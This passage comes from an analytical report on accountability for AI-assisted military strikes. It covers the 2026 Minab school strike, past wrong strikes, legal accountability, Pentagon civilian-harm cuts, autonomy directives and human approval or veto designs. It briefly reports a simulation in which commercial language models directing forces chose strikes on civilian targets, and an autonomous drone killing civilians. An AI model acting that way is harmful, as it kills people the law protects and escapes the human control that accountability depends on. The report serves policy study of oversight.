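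Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). These would be different failures. If the intelligence was outdated, a reviewer could have checked the target against its file and found that everything matched. The reviewer would have needed a recent image or another source to discover the mistake. The controller at Gaora Tui had similarly checked the bomber crew's reports against video from the crew's own camera.

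If someone did give a warning, at least one person caught the error and the failure came later, as it did off Le Havre when staff overruled the wing commander. If staff accepted the software's output without asking how old its data was, that would be automation bias.

Nobody has publicly established what AI did in this strike. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, states that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran. Maven was therefore probably involved in this one, but "supported" could mean anything from proposing the school as a target to passing on an order that people had prepared without it. In March, Livingstone reported that former officials blamed people rather than AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said in June that he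 did not know what role, if any, the company's model Claude had played.

The Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation by 26 November, nearly nine months after the strike. The findings would settle AI's role only if they showed who or what first nominated the building as a target, when anyone had last checked its use, and what the approving officer saw on the screen.

AI might also have helped to prevent the strike. Software can compare new satellite images with old target files much faster than analysts can, and it could flag a change such as a new wall. But someone would have had to give it that task and make sure a person followed up on the results.

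### How long a review takes

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. One person approving 1,000 targets in that time, without a break, would have had about 86 seconds for each.

A more careful review needs a larger staff. Spending twenty minutes on each of 1,000 targets takes about 333 hours of work. A headquarters would need 14 posts staffed round the clock to finish within a day.

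| Time on each target | Total work for 1,000 targets | Posts staffed for 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 86 seconds | 24 hours | 1 |
| 5 minutes | 83 hours | 4 |
| 20 minutes | 333 hours | 14 |
| 1 hour | 1,000 hours | 42 |

Staffing 14 posts around the clock in eight-hour shifts takes 42 people, before allowing for breaks. A large military can staff that, so careful review is possible even at a high strike rate. But a commander would have to assign those people to reviewing and keep them there.

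The strike rate alone is not enough to determine how long anyone spent on a target. Staff may have reviewed many of the first day's targets months or years before the war. If they had already examined 900 of the 1,000, a single approver would have had more than 14 minutes for each of the remaining 100. Several officers may also have shared the work, and they may have approved some targets in groups.

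Early reports that Israeli officers had only seconds to decide on each target generated by Lavender were probably incorrect, according to Kahn and colleagues, who cite later reporting by The Washington Post. They attribute the way the army used Lavender to the level of confidence its commanders chose to accept. If they are right, more time per target would not have been enough, because a reviewer could have followed the rules carefully and still approved a target on weak evidence.

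In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). Approvers need current information as well as time. An approver might need only a minute to confirm a target that an analyst checked against fresh images the day before. But if nobody has looked at the site since the building became a school, the approver could spend 20 minutes rereading the file without finding out.

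## Who answers for a wrong strike

A careful officer can approve a strike on a school because the targeting file is out of date, even if everyone who handled the file followed the rules. The victims' families will still want someone to answer for the deaths. There are several ways to seek accountability, and each requires different proof.

| Form of accountability | What someone must prove | How divided authority gets in the way |
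|---|---|---|
| Military discipline | A person had a duty and failed in it, on purpose or through neglect | Several people share the duty, or each thinks it belongs to another |
| Criminal trial | A person committed a defined crime with the required state of mind | Nobody may have known enough to intend the harm |
| Command responsibility | Subordinates committed crimes, and a commander who knew or should have known failed to act | One commander may control the force while another receives the reports |
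| State responsibility | A state's forces or officials broke its international obligations | Allies can dispute whose act it was |
| Public inquiry | Nothing beforehand, because investigators are looking for the facts | Each organisation holds only part of the record |
| Compensation | In court, a legal right to payment; for a voluntary payment, often only that the person suffered harm | Victims may not know whose forces to claim against |

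Criminal cases often depend on what one person knew. The law of war forbids attacks on civilians, and attacks on military targets if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Investigators judge attackers by what they could expect at the time, not by the final death toll. When many people share the work of a strike, each may know too little to be guilty. At Baghuz, the officer who authorised the strike did not know about the crowd by the river. Staff in Qatar could see the crowd but had not authorised the strike.

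### Command responsibility

Command responsibility in criminal law covers only crimes committed by a commander's subordinates, so it is much narrower than the everyday military sense, in which commanders are responsible for everything their units do. Under the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, prosecutors must prove that subordinates committed a crime, such as a deliberate attack on civilians, and that the commander had effective control over them. They must also prove that the commander knew or should have known of the crimes and did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent, punish or report them. The crimes must also have resulted from the commander's failure to control the troops properly.

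Treaties differ on how much a commander must have known to be guilty. Under the court's treaty, commanders can be guilty for failing to find out what they should have known. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on wars between states, requires at least that the commander had information pointing to the crimes. That is harder to prove if the reports went to a different headquarters.

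Divided authority can also limit what a commander can do about a crime. In 2018, appeal judges at the International Criminal Court acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese militia leader whose troops had committed murder and rape in the Central African Republic. The majority thought the trial judges had paid too little attention to how hard it was to investigate troops from a distance, in a foreign country.

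Prosecutors will usually fail to prove that a mistaken strike was a crime. If a pilot bombs a wedding party, honestly believing it is an enemy convoy, the pilot has probably committed no war crime, so there is no subordinate's crime for which to hold the general responsible. The same applies if software caused the pilot's mistake, because a program cannot commit a crime.

### Tarnak Farm, 17 April 2002

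Canadian soldiers were practising with live ammunition at Tarnak Farm, near Kandahar, Afghanistan, when two American F-16s passed overhead at night. Major Harry Schmidt, one of the pilots, thought someone was shooting at the jets. An air controller told him to hold his fire. Schmidt replied that he was attacking in self-defence and dropped a 500-pound laser-guided bomb, which killed four Canadians and wounded eight.

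Schmidt at first faced much heavier charges, including manslaughter, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pilot Guilty in Soldiers’ Deaths in Afghanistan*. In June 2003, Lieutenant General Bruce Carlson decided not to court-martial either pilot. He reprimanded the lead pilot, Major William Umbach, for leadership failures, according to the U.S. Air Force's *AF won’t court-martial F-16 pilots*. He offered Schmidt nonjudicial punishment, in which a senior officer decides guilt and the penalty without a trial.

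Six days later, Schmidt chose a court-martial instead. The U.S. Air Force's *Major getting Article 15 for friendly fire incident* reports that he withdrew that request the following year. In July 2004, Carlson found him guilty of dereliction of duty. The reprimand stated that he had "flagrantly disregarded a direct order from the controlling agency", according to the U.S. Air Force's *Pilot reprimanded, fined in friendly fire incident*. He also lost $5,672, about a month's pay.

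That was roughly the largest fine Carlson could impose. He could also have confined Schmidt to quarters for 30 days, according to the Air Force release *General Carlson's Decisions in Tarnak Farms Cases*, but did not. Schmidt stayed in the Air National Guard but could no longer fly for it, the Canadian broadcaster CBC reported in *Indepth*. Another general rejected his appeal in August (U.S. Air Force, *Air Force general denies Schmidt appeal*, 2004).

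The case against Schmidt was unusually simple, because he had been ordered to wait and did not. In his defence, he said his superiors had never told him about the Canadian exercise. If so, whoever failed to pass on the information also contributed to the deaths. But this did not clear Schmidt, since the order to hold fire applied no matter who was firing on the ground. The punishment covered only the failures in and around his cockpit.

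### Kunduz, 4 September 2009

At Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan, the German colonel Georg Klein ordered a strike that American pilots carried out. Klein led a German-run base under the tactical control of a NATO regional command, but Germany kept the power to discipline and prosecute him. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Hanan v. Germany* (2021) describes the night of the strike in detail and calls him "Colonel K."

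Insurgents had hijacked two fuel tankers, which became stuck on a sandbank about seven kilometres from the base. To lighten them, the insurgents had people from nearby villages siphon off fuel. An aircraft's camera showed Klein's command centre the tankers and many people. An informant said that all the people were insurgents. Klein had a captain call the informant at least seven times through an interpreter.

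When the first aircraft ran low on fuel, NATO headquarters told Klein's staff that it could send another only if troops were in contact with the enemy. Klein declared "troops in contact", although none were. Two American F-15s arrived, and their pilots suggested flying low over the tankers to scatter the people. Klein refused, and also turned down the larger bombs they recommended. At 1:49 a.m., on his order, they dropped two 500-pound bombs. The dead included Abdul Hanan's two sons, who were 12 and 8.

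Nobody established how many people died. An Afghan commission counted 99 dead, 30 of them civilians, while the United Nations mission counted 74 civilian deaths. Germany's federal prosecutor thought about 50 people had probably been killed or injured, most of them Taliban.

The prosecutor closed the criminal case in April 2010. To convict Klein of the war crime of a disproportionate attack, he would have had to prove that Klein was certain the strike would cause excessive civilian harm. He believed Klein, who said he had expected no civilian harm, because the informant had been reliable before, it was the middle of the night, and the nearest village was at least 850 metres away. The prosecutor also ruled out murder because he considered the strike lawful under the law of war. He added that even several dozen expected civilian deaths would not have been out of all proportion to the military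 advantage.

Any breach of NATO's rules of engagement was irrelevant to that conclusion, because those rules were stricter than the law. A German parliamentary inquiry found that Klein had partly broken the rules and should not have ordered the strike, but it called his decision "comprehensible" because he had acted to protect his soldiers. *ECHR, Hanan v. Germany*, Rešlová's teaching case based on the judgment, asks students whether "comprehensible" can mean the same as "lawful". The two words do not mean the same thing, and a country may need more than a prosecutor because an inquiry can find that an order was wrong without having to prove a crime. A government minister also resigned over the affair, according to the legal blog Völkerrechtsblog.

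Germany paid $5,000 for each of 91 people killed and 11 injured, without admitting that it owed the money. It paid for about twice as many casualties as its prosecutor considered probable. A voluntary payment needs much less proof than a prosecution, so families are paid sooner, but it doesn't establish who was at fault.

Two survivors sued the German state for a total of 90,000 euros and got nothing. In 2016, Germany's highest civil court ruled that the state was not liable for breaches of duty by soldiers on missions abroad, according to the broadcaster DW. A lower court had explained that only a victim's own state can claim compensation from another state for violations of international law, as the ICRC's *Afghanistan, Bombing of a Civilian Truck* records. The Afghan government relied on German troops for its defence, so it had little reason to bring such a claim.

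Hanan took the case to the European Court of Human Rights, complaining only about the quality of the investigation. Five European governments, including Britain and France, argued that the case fell outside the human rights convention because the UN Security Council had ultimate authority over the NATO force. In February 2021, the court ruled that the convention did require Germany to investigate, because only Germany could prosecute its troops and the law of war already required it to investigate a possible war crime. Otherwise, an agreement between allies could have left the Afghan authorities unable to prosecute anyone and the German authorities with no duty to pursue a prosecution.

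The court then found that Germany had investigated well enough. It criticised Klein's part in interviews and visits after the strike, since the investigation concerned his own conduct. Soldiers under his command had also been the first investigators to reach the site. But the decision not to prosecute depended mainly on his state of mind, and investigators had immediately secured evidence of this that he could not have altered, namely the radio recordings and the jets' infrared video. In *European Court of Human Rights judgment on Germany’s responsibility* (2021), ECCHR, the legal organisation that had brought the case, welcomed the duty to investigate but was disappointed with the outcome.

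The court's reasoning about Klein's state of mind is sound, but recordings of what a command centre's staff said and saw cannot show whether the informant was telling the truth. Klein checked repeatedly, as the controller at Gaora Tui had, but each time he asked the same source who the people were. The American pilots had been told that troops were in contact, which made the strike look more urgent than it was. An investigator who examines only one of these people will find a fairly reasonable decision based on what someone else said.

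### Kabul, 29 August 2021

On 26 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Kabul airport. Three days later, an American strike cell followed a white Toyota around the city for about eight hours, believing that the driver was preparing another attack. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. A drone fired a missile at the car in the courtyard of his home, killing him and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

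American officials first defended the strike and then, on 17 September, admitted it was a mistake. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and blamed poor communication and confirmation bias, in which people read new evidence as support for what they already believe. The drone's video showed a child at the house about two minutes before the launch, though Said thought this was easy to miss in real time. He found no violation of the law of war and no criminal negligence. In December, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted his senior commanders' advice to discipline no one.

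Nobody in the strike cell had disobeyed an order to wait, as Schmidt had. Each person could give a reason for sharing the group's belief, often that the others shared it. Confirmation bias explains the mistake, but it does not settle whether anyone had a duty to test the belief during those eight hours. Said recommended that future strike cells include people whose job is to challenge the others' assumptions, which suggests that nobody clearly had that duty. The change is sensible, and it would also make discipline fairer, because an investigator could ask whether those people had done their job.

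Inquiries into other wrong strikes have also rarely led to serious penalties.

| Case | Outcome for the people involved |
|---|---|
| Shooting across a corps boundary, 1991 | The Army fully upheld one admonition, for an officer whose unit had come under attack |
| Black Hawk shootdown, 1994 | One court-martial, ending in acquittal, and ten administrative letters |
| Tornado shootdown, 2003 | The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had followed its rules of engagement |
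| Baghuz, 2019 | A general's review cleared the ground force commander |
| Minab school, 2026 | The Pentagon had published no findings by 26 November |

### Whether anyone is left to blame

Some philosophers expect learning machines to make blame harder to assign. Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in 2004. People normally blame a machine's maker or operator because those people understand the machine and control what it does. But a machine that learns can behave in ways neither could predict, so Matthias argued that it would be unfair to blame either.

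Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that no one could fairly be held responsible for an autonomous weapon's wrong strike. The programmers may have warned that the weapon would sometimes choose wrongly, the commander could not foresee its choice, and it makes no sense to punish a machine. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can answer for the deaths.

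The political theorist Dennis Thompson had described a similar difficulty among human officials in 1980. In his "problem of many hands", so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. Thompson proposed still judging each official individually, by what they had contributed and whether ignorance or pressure excused it.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried that the human operator nearest to a machine would wrongly take the blame, protecting the machine and the organisation behind it. She called this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a study of drone swarms in disaster response, Longo (2026) expects the same problem unless organisations state in advance which roles are responsible for what.

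Armed forces answer these worries by saying that a commander who orders an attack is responsible for it, whatever tool he or she used. Commanders have long relied on radars, maps and informants that they could not fully check, and a new tool does not remove their duty to take precautions. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) also hold that a machine carries out a process but does not decide anything in the moral sense, and that people are responsible for how they use it.

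Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar who studied how air forces plan strikes, adds that no single person controlled the whole process even before AI. A pilot may bomb coordinates that others chose, using a weapon that others matched to the target, after a legal review that the pilot never sees. There may be no one person who fully understood the attack.

The cases best support Ekelhof's and Thompson's arguments. Kabul comes closest to a responsibility gap, since ten people died and nobody was punished, but Said attributed the strike to failures of human judgement and communication, not to an unpredictable machine. Software that learns could widen such a gap, but armed forces can produce one without it.

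The moral crumple zone fits only some of these cases. Schmidt was the operator nearest to the weapon and took most of the punishment, but he had ignored an order. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado were also the nearest operators, but the British inquiry mostly blamed the equipment and procedures. The *Gettysburg* is a better example, because the Navy's public summary focused on the captain and crew and left out the ship's faulty equipment.

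Commanders remain responsible for a wrong strike. This rule ensures that investigators have someone to question, but whether that person faces any consequence depends on what he or she knew and had a duty to find out. Everyone knew from the first day that Klein was responsible for the order at Kunduz, but prosecutors found no crime because he had believed the wrong information.

### Software from a private company

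Palantir's position that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets implies that the military customer, not the supplier, answers for a strike. The company is right that it cannot order an attack, but its engineers may be the only people who know that a recent update made the software worse at telling buses from lorries. A commander cannot account for that weakness unless someone discloses it.

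Under the US Supreme Court's decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a military supplier is generally not liable for a design fault if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment matched them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers that the supplier knew about and the government did not. It is unclear how courts would apply this test to a model that learns from data, because no specification can list everything the model will do.

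The officials who choose the software also affect the risk. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had three commercial language models direct forces in 90 simulated crises. LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini-2.5 chose 0.90. These were general-purpose models, now outdated, and not the versions that armed forces use. But the gap supports Drinkall's argument that choosing a model also means accepting a certain level of legal and moral risk. The official who signs the contract for the model is unlikely to appear in an investigation of a single strike.

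An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, describes the problem from the officer's side. At 2:47 a.m., an ally's software recommends a target with a confidence of 0.94. Intelligence staff the officer has never met have spent sixteen hours studying the target's movements. The officer has ninety seconds to decide, and the legal adviser has thirty to advise. No published Australian doctrine explains how to check such a recommendation, so the officer improvises a procedure.

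The Cove's article bases the officer's accountability on command responsibility under Additional Protocol I, which only loosely fits the case. An officer who personally authorises a strike answers directly for that decision and for taking feasible precautions to check the target. Command responsibility would apply to the officer's superiors, and only if the officer had committed a crime. This matters because those superiors had the officer rely on an ally's software without a procedure for checking it, and criminal law may not cover that failure.

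Holly Cullen (2026) raises a similar question in *Rules of engagement*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven. She thinks AI changes little for states, which should answer for the output of software they use much as they answer for their soldiers. She expects more trouble with individual responsibility. In her view, "the software told me to" should be no better a defence than "I was following orders". But she asks how far up the chain of command responsibility moves, and where it stops, if a soldier has neither the information nor the freedom to challenge a target.

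Responsibility for a wrong strike depends partly on what the person who approved it could check. Wood and Rebera imagine software that flags an unarmed man as a threat. An officer who approved an attack on him without looking at the video would deserve blame. If the officer had no way to check the software's label, the people who supplied the software would bear more responsibility.

### What the records would have to show

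Investigators of the Kunduz strike relied on recordings that were secured immediately. Investigators could not use the gun-camera film from Nasiriyah or the task force's drone footage from Baghuz, because neither had been preserved. Targeting software could make such losses rarer, because it can store each step automatically.

The Cove's article proposes that after a strike based on an AI recommendation, the unit should record which model made it, how confident the model was, how people verified the target, and any warning about the training data. The model's name matters because developers often replace and retrain models, so an investigator who tests a later version may not reproduce the mistake. The record would include a warning, for instance, if an ally had supplied the model or nobody knew where its training data came from.

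To investigate a wrong strike, an investigator would need a log that records more than the software's confidence in the target. A confidence of 0.94 means little without a record of how often targets with that score turned out to be correct. The log would also need the date of each image and report behind the recommendation, and the name of whoever chose the confidence threshold. It would have to show what was on the approver's screen, which files the approver opened, and how long the decision took. The investigator would also need to see the targets that the software ranked lower or left out in order to judge its ranking.

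A log that records only approvals could do harm. If it shows only that a captain clicked "approve" at 2:48, it identifies someone to blame without showing whether the captain could have spotted the error. Longo warns that audit trails and similar requirements may "merely demonstrate control on paper". Staff who know the log will count a completed checklist may concentrate on completing it.

Who keeps the log matters too. The European court criticised Klein's involvement in the investigation of his own order. A unit that can edit its own targeting records would have a similar conflict of interest, as would a supplier whose software may be at fault. An office outside both could hold a copy of the log, with secret material removed before any public release. Even the best log would cover only the attacker's side of a strike, so someone would also have to find out who died.

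### The inspector general's review

The Pentagon had started to build a system for that. Its 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm had 11 objectives and 133 actions, including a central database of incidents and a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to advise commanders. The DoD Inspector General (2026) reported in May 2026 that the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed four by February 2025. By the end of September 2025, when it should have finished, it had not fully completed any of the 11.

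Some of the trouble arose because responsibility was spread across many offices. The steering committee did not decide which offices were responsible for each action until December 2024, with less than a year to go. Even then, it assigned some actions only to "combatant commands", without naming any. Offices reported their own progress in a tracking tool that one official called incomplete and inaccurate. The Joint Staff disputed several of these findings, but the inspector general replied that it had offered no new evidence.

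Then, in February 2025, the Pentagon's acting policy chief and the Army secretary each proposed closing the centre or cutting it sharply. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but offices had already acted as if he had agreed. The steering committee stopped meeting, staff left, and the Army stopped paying for the database, which was due to start operating in October 2025. It also stopped paying the instructors who taught "red teaming", which Said had recommended after Kabul as a way to challenge a group's assumptions.

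The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War* reports that the centre shrank from 40 staff to nine, and that those who remained said they could not investigate incidents such as the Minab school strike. Central Command, which ran the war with Iran, had one person left working on civilian protection. It had asked to keep all 16, warning that cuts would increase the risk of misidentifying targets, according to ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026).

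The loss of the database directly weakens accountability. The Intercept (2026) reported that the top American commander for the Iran war dismissed reports of civilian casualties and said the military had no way to corroborate reported strikes on hospitals and schools. The defunded database could have helped corroborate them. The centre's former head of harm assessments told the outlet that the inspector general's report was a "whitewash" that played down the damage.

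Federal law requires the Pentagon to have and follow a policy on civilian casualties, and to run the centre. The inspector general concluded that the department "may not comply", while Just Security reads the same report as evidence that the department is already breaking the law. At a hearing that week, Representative Adam Smith told the Army secretary, Dan Driscoll, that the Army was violating the law. Driscoll replied that some of the disruption came from reorganisation and that the Pentagon remained committed to reducing civilian harm, according to Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026). The inspector general had recommended a plan to ensure compliance, but the Pentagon's policy chief did not agree that one was needed, so the recommendation remained unresolved.

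*Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon also developed an AI assistant to speed up this work. The New Republic cites a defence official who said that Maven offered civilians a "better layer of protection". Software could help a small staff sort reports and compare them with strike records, but if it uses the same target files as the strike, it may repeat the same mistake. Somebody also still has to speak to survivors and decide whom to believe.

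In August 2026, ProPublica reported that the Pentagon might partly revive the programme. Restoring posts would help, but the new staff would also need the incident database and permission to investigate strikes such as the one on Minab.

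## Rules and proposals for dividing authority between people and AI

Investigators usually judge the people behind a wrong strike by the rules in force at the time. American rules on AI are fairly detailed for weapons that choose their own targets but much looser for software that proposes targets to people.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rules on autonomy are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each attack.

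Under the directive, a weapon that chooses its own targets counts as autonomous even if an operator can step in. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific group of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, so a missile sent after it is semi-autonomous. A missile sent to find any tank of a certain model in a valley is autonomous, because a tank model does not count as a specific group.

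Both kinds must pass realistic tests against an enemy who is trying to defeat them, and developers must test them again after changing the software. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from the operator. The controls must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs.

Autonomous weapons generally also need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins and again before troops receive them. A substantial change to a weapon's algorithms or intended targets requires a new approval. The deputy defense secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

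Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review, though not from testing. The same exemption applies to supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target objects and not people. A new air defence system with an automatic mode like the Patriot's would probably qualify. The exemption makes sense when a crew has only a minute to stop an attack, but it means the three officials may never examine the kind of system that has already shot down friendly aircraft.

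The directive does not apply to systems "that are not weapon systems". Yet its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as identifying possible targets, pointing them out to an operator and ranking them. The directive could therefore cover a ranking algorithm in a gun turret but not the same algorithm in a headquarters. Whether it covers Maven depends on whether Maven is a weapon, which is disputed.

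CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to end the dispute by treating the whole chain of software behind a strike as a weapon system in its own right. That would apply testing rules to software that badly needs them, but it could also cover weather forecasts and mapping programs, which affect strikes. A narrower rule could cover only software that proposes targets, ranks them or matches weapons to them.

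### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. The memorandum also reversed several oversight requirements from the Biden administration, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how he would protect American troops and allies if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement. Gallego warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire as well as civilian harm.

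By early December, three months after the deadline, no credible public report of a revised directive had appeared. The Pentagon may have approved one without announcing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April. The 2023 text remains the latest public version.

### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

The new targeting doctrine is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not released it. Bloomberg reviewed a copy and described it in a report carried by NDTV. According to the doctrine, a person currently starts each action. A new chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would move people from in the loop to on the loop. The chapter also says that the speed of future wars and the progress of America's rivals may require completely autonomous systems.

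A chapter about the future does not by itself allow a headquarters to stop approving strikes today. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", but somebody has to decide which decisions are critical. Doctrine also influences what armed forces buy and how they train, and officers who have trained for years to monitor an AI system may find it hard to go back to approving each strike.

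The doctrine also cautions against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix adds that automation does not replace human thinking or active communication. The doctrine calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI but does not supply any.

Whatever tools they use, commanders remain responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of strikes in their area, and for obeying the law of war and the rules of engagement. This responsibility is hard to reconcile with AI that starts attacks. If a system attacks a radio mast at 3 a.m. while the officer on duty is watching eleven other attacks, the commander is responsible for the timing but did not choose it. To have any real control over the timing, the commander would have needed to decide in advance when the system could attack.

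### British and Australian wording

Britain's military AI rules call for "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove. A broader British policy promises meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement", so the amount of involvement can vary with the weapon and the situation. Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness and industry, used similar language in an answer to Parliament, which UA.News reported in December 2026 in *UK backs UN work on autonomous weapons document*. He said people must stay responsible and accountable for the use of force, and must be involved when forces use weapons that detect, select and attack targets.

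Six months earlier, British defence officials were considering whether to drop the requirement that humans always choose the targets. According to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), one told the Financial Times that Britain's adversaries "won't care about having a human in the loop". Britain has since changed prime minister. Pollard's answer would fit either keeping or dropping that requirement, because a person can be "involved" by choosing each target or by setting limits for a machine that chooses.

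Britain also depends on American technology. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) describes new British partnerships on military AI with Ukraine and the United States, and calls for mandatory testing and more openness about how the armed forces use such systems. If British officers use American software, its screens and default settings may affect their decisions more than the wording of British policy does.

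In a policy published in March 2026, Australia promised to obey domestic and international law and to preserve individual accountability for decisions made with AI, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Artificial intelligence*. These principles do not include the checking procedure that The Cove's article described as missing. In practice, Australian officers in a coalition follow whatever standard their partner has built into the software.

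The Cove's article suggests filling this gap with a grid of five stages of targeting, three levels of urgency and three roles for the AI, from supporting a decision to carrying one out. Each of the 45 combinations would have its own procedure. An officer under pressure could not consult such a grid, but a unit could practise the few combinations it expects to meet.

Requiring "judgment", "oversight" or "accountability" could lead to different habits. An officer who must exercise judgment needs evidence to judge, while one who oversees a system might only need to know that it is working normally. Accountability determines who must answer for a strike afterwards, but not what that person must check first. None of the three terms specifies how old a satellite image may be or how long an officer should look at it.

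### The UN talks after November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. At a conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, they agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument. Government experts will work on the text and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

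Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" in the mandate, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The United States and Russia opposed binding rules. In October, the General Assembly had voted 163 to five, with nine abstentions, for a resolution calling for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it, according to allAfrica's *Africa Cannot Afford to Delay Regulating Autonomous Weapons*. The majority that supported it cannot impose negotiations in Geneva, because the convention's members decide by consensus and any one of them can block an agreement, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* explains.

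The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. Britain, which used to consider existing law sufficient, joined the November consensus.

The law of war already applies to autonomous weapons, even without a new treaty. The treaty talks concern these weapons, which Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) describes as selecting and attacking targets without human intervention in those steps. A treaty with that scope would not cover Maven as long as a person orders each strike. Even if the Red Cross gets the treaty it wants, each country may be left to set its own rules for software that only proposes targets.

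### Six ways to share a decision

Armed forces could divide the work between people and software in at least six ways, and could combine several of them.

| Design | What a person decides | What happens if the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval | Whether each attack goes ahead | No attack |
| Human veto | Whether to stop an attack the system has started | The attack goes ahead |
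| Limits set by a commander | The area, period and kinds of target, in advance | The system attacks within the limits |
| Authority that shifts with confidence | The doubtful cases, and what counts as doubtful | Confident cases go ahead and doubtful ones wait |
| AI as a checker | The target, and how to respond to a warning | Depends on whether a warning blocks the strike |
| Minimum decision time | Whether to attack, after a set wait | No attack |

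Earlier strikes provide a rough test of each design, but the test is biased because inquiries usually follow disasters, and few people hear about bad strikes that a reviewer stopped.

### Human approval of each strike

Under one approach, software may find and rank targets, but an authorised person must order any attack before it begins. The Pentagon says it already works this way, and Anthropic has argued that people should make the final decision to use force.

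Human approval does little good when the approver sees only what the software shows. People decided to fire at the Tornado and at the jets returning to the *Harry S. Truman*, and a commander authorised the bombs at Baghuz, so a rule requiring human approval would have changed nothing in those cases. Approval may also have failed at Minab, where, according to Cole and Wilkinson, an AI algorithm reportedly identified the school as a target and human reviewers missed the mistake.

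Requiring pilots to hear a clear "yes" before firing might have helped over northern Iraq in 1994, where the airborne command officer and some of the pilots had different ideas about who could authorise fire. The officer would at least have known that an attack was coming. He believed the Black Hawks had landed, so he could still have approved it, but he would have had a reason to ask the controllers around him.

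Human approval also requires a working radio link. Semafor reports that drones in Ukraine increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts them off from their operators. In July 2026, a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians, reportedly the first documented civilian deaths in that war from a weapon with no human involvement. If a force requires approval, some of its drones will lose contact and never attack, a military disadvantage that grows as jamming improves.

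### A human veto

The April doctrine's "human monitoring" points towards a veto. Supporters value the speed, especially against an enemy whose machines do not wait for anyone.

The main problem is that one person can follow only so many attacks. Suppose a system starts 60 attacks an hour and the supervisor has two minutes to stop each one. On average, two attacks could still be stopped at any moment, which a careful officer might manage. If the system started 1,000 an hour, the top rate claimed for Maven's recommendations, the supervisor would have about 33 to follow at once, and letting one proceed would be almost no evidence that they had judged it acceptable.

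A veto seems to have worked at least once, a week before the Black Hawk shootdown, when the airborne command officer told F-15 pilots to leave an Iraqi aircraft alone. It failed on the day of the shootdown because he did not know an attack was coming. At Nasiriyah and aboard the *Gettysburg*, people called for a halt, but their calls did not stop the firing in time.

The directive requires supervised autonomous weapons to let an operator end an attack before it does unacceptable damage. For that to work, the system would have to notify the operator before starting each attack. The order to stop would also have to reach the weapon directly, because an order that passes through two headquarters will often arrive after the bomb has hit.

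### Limits set by a commander

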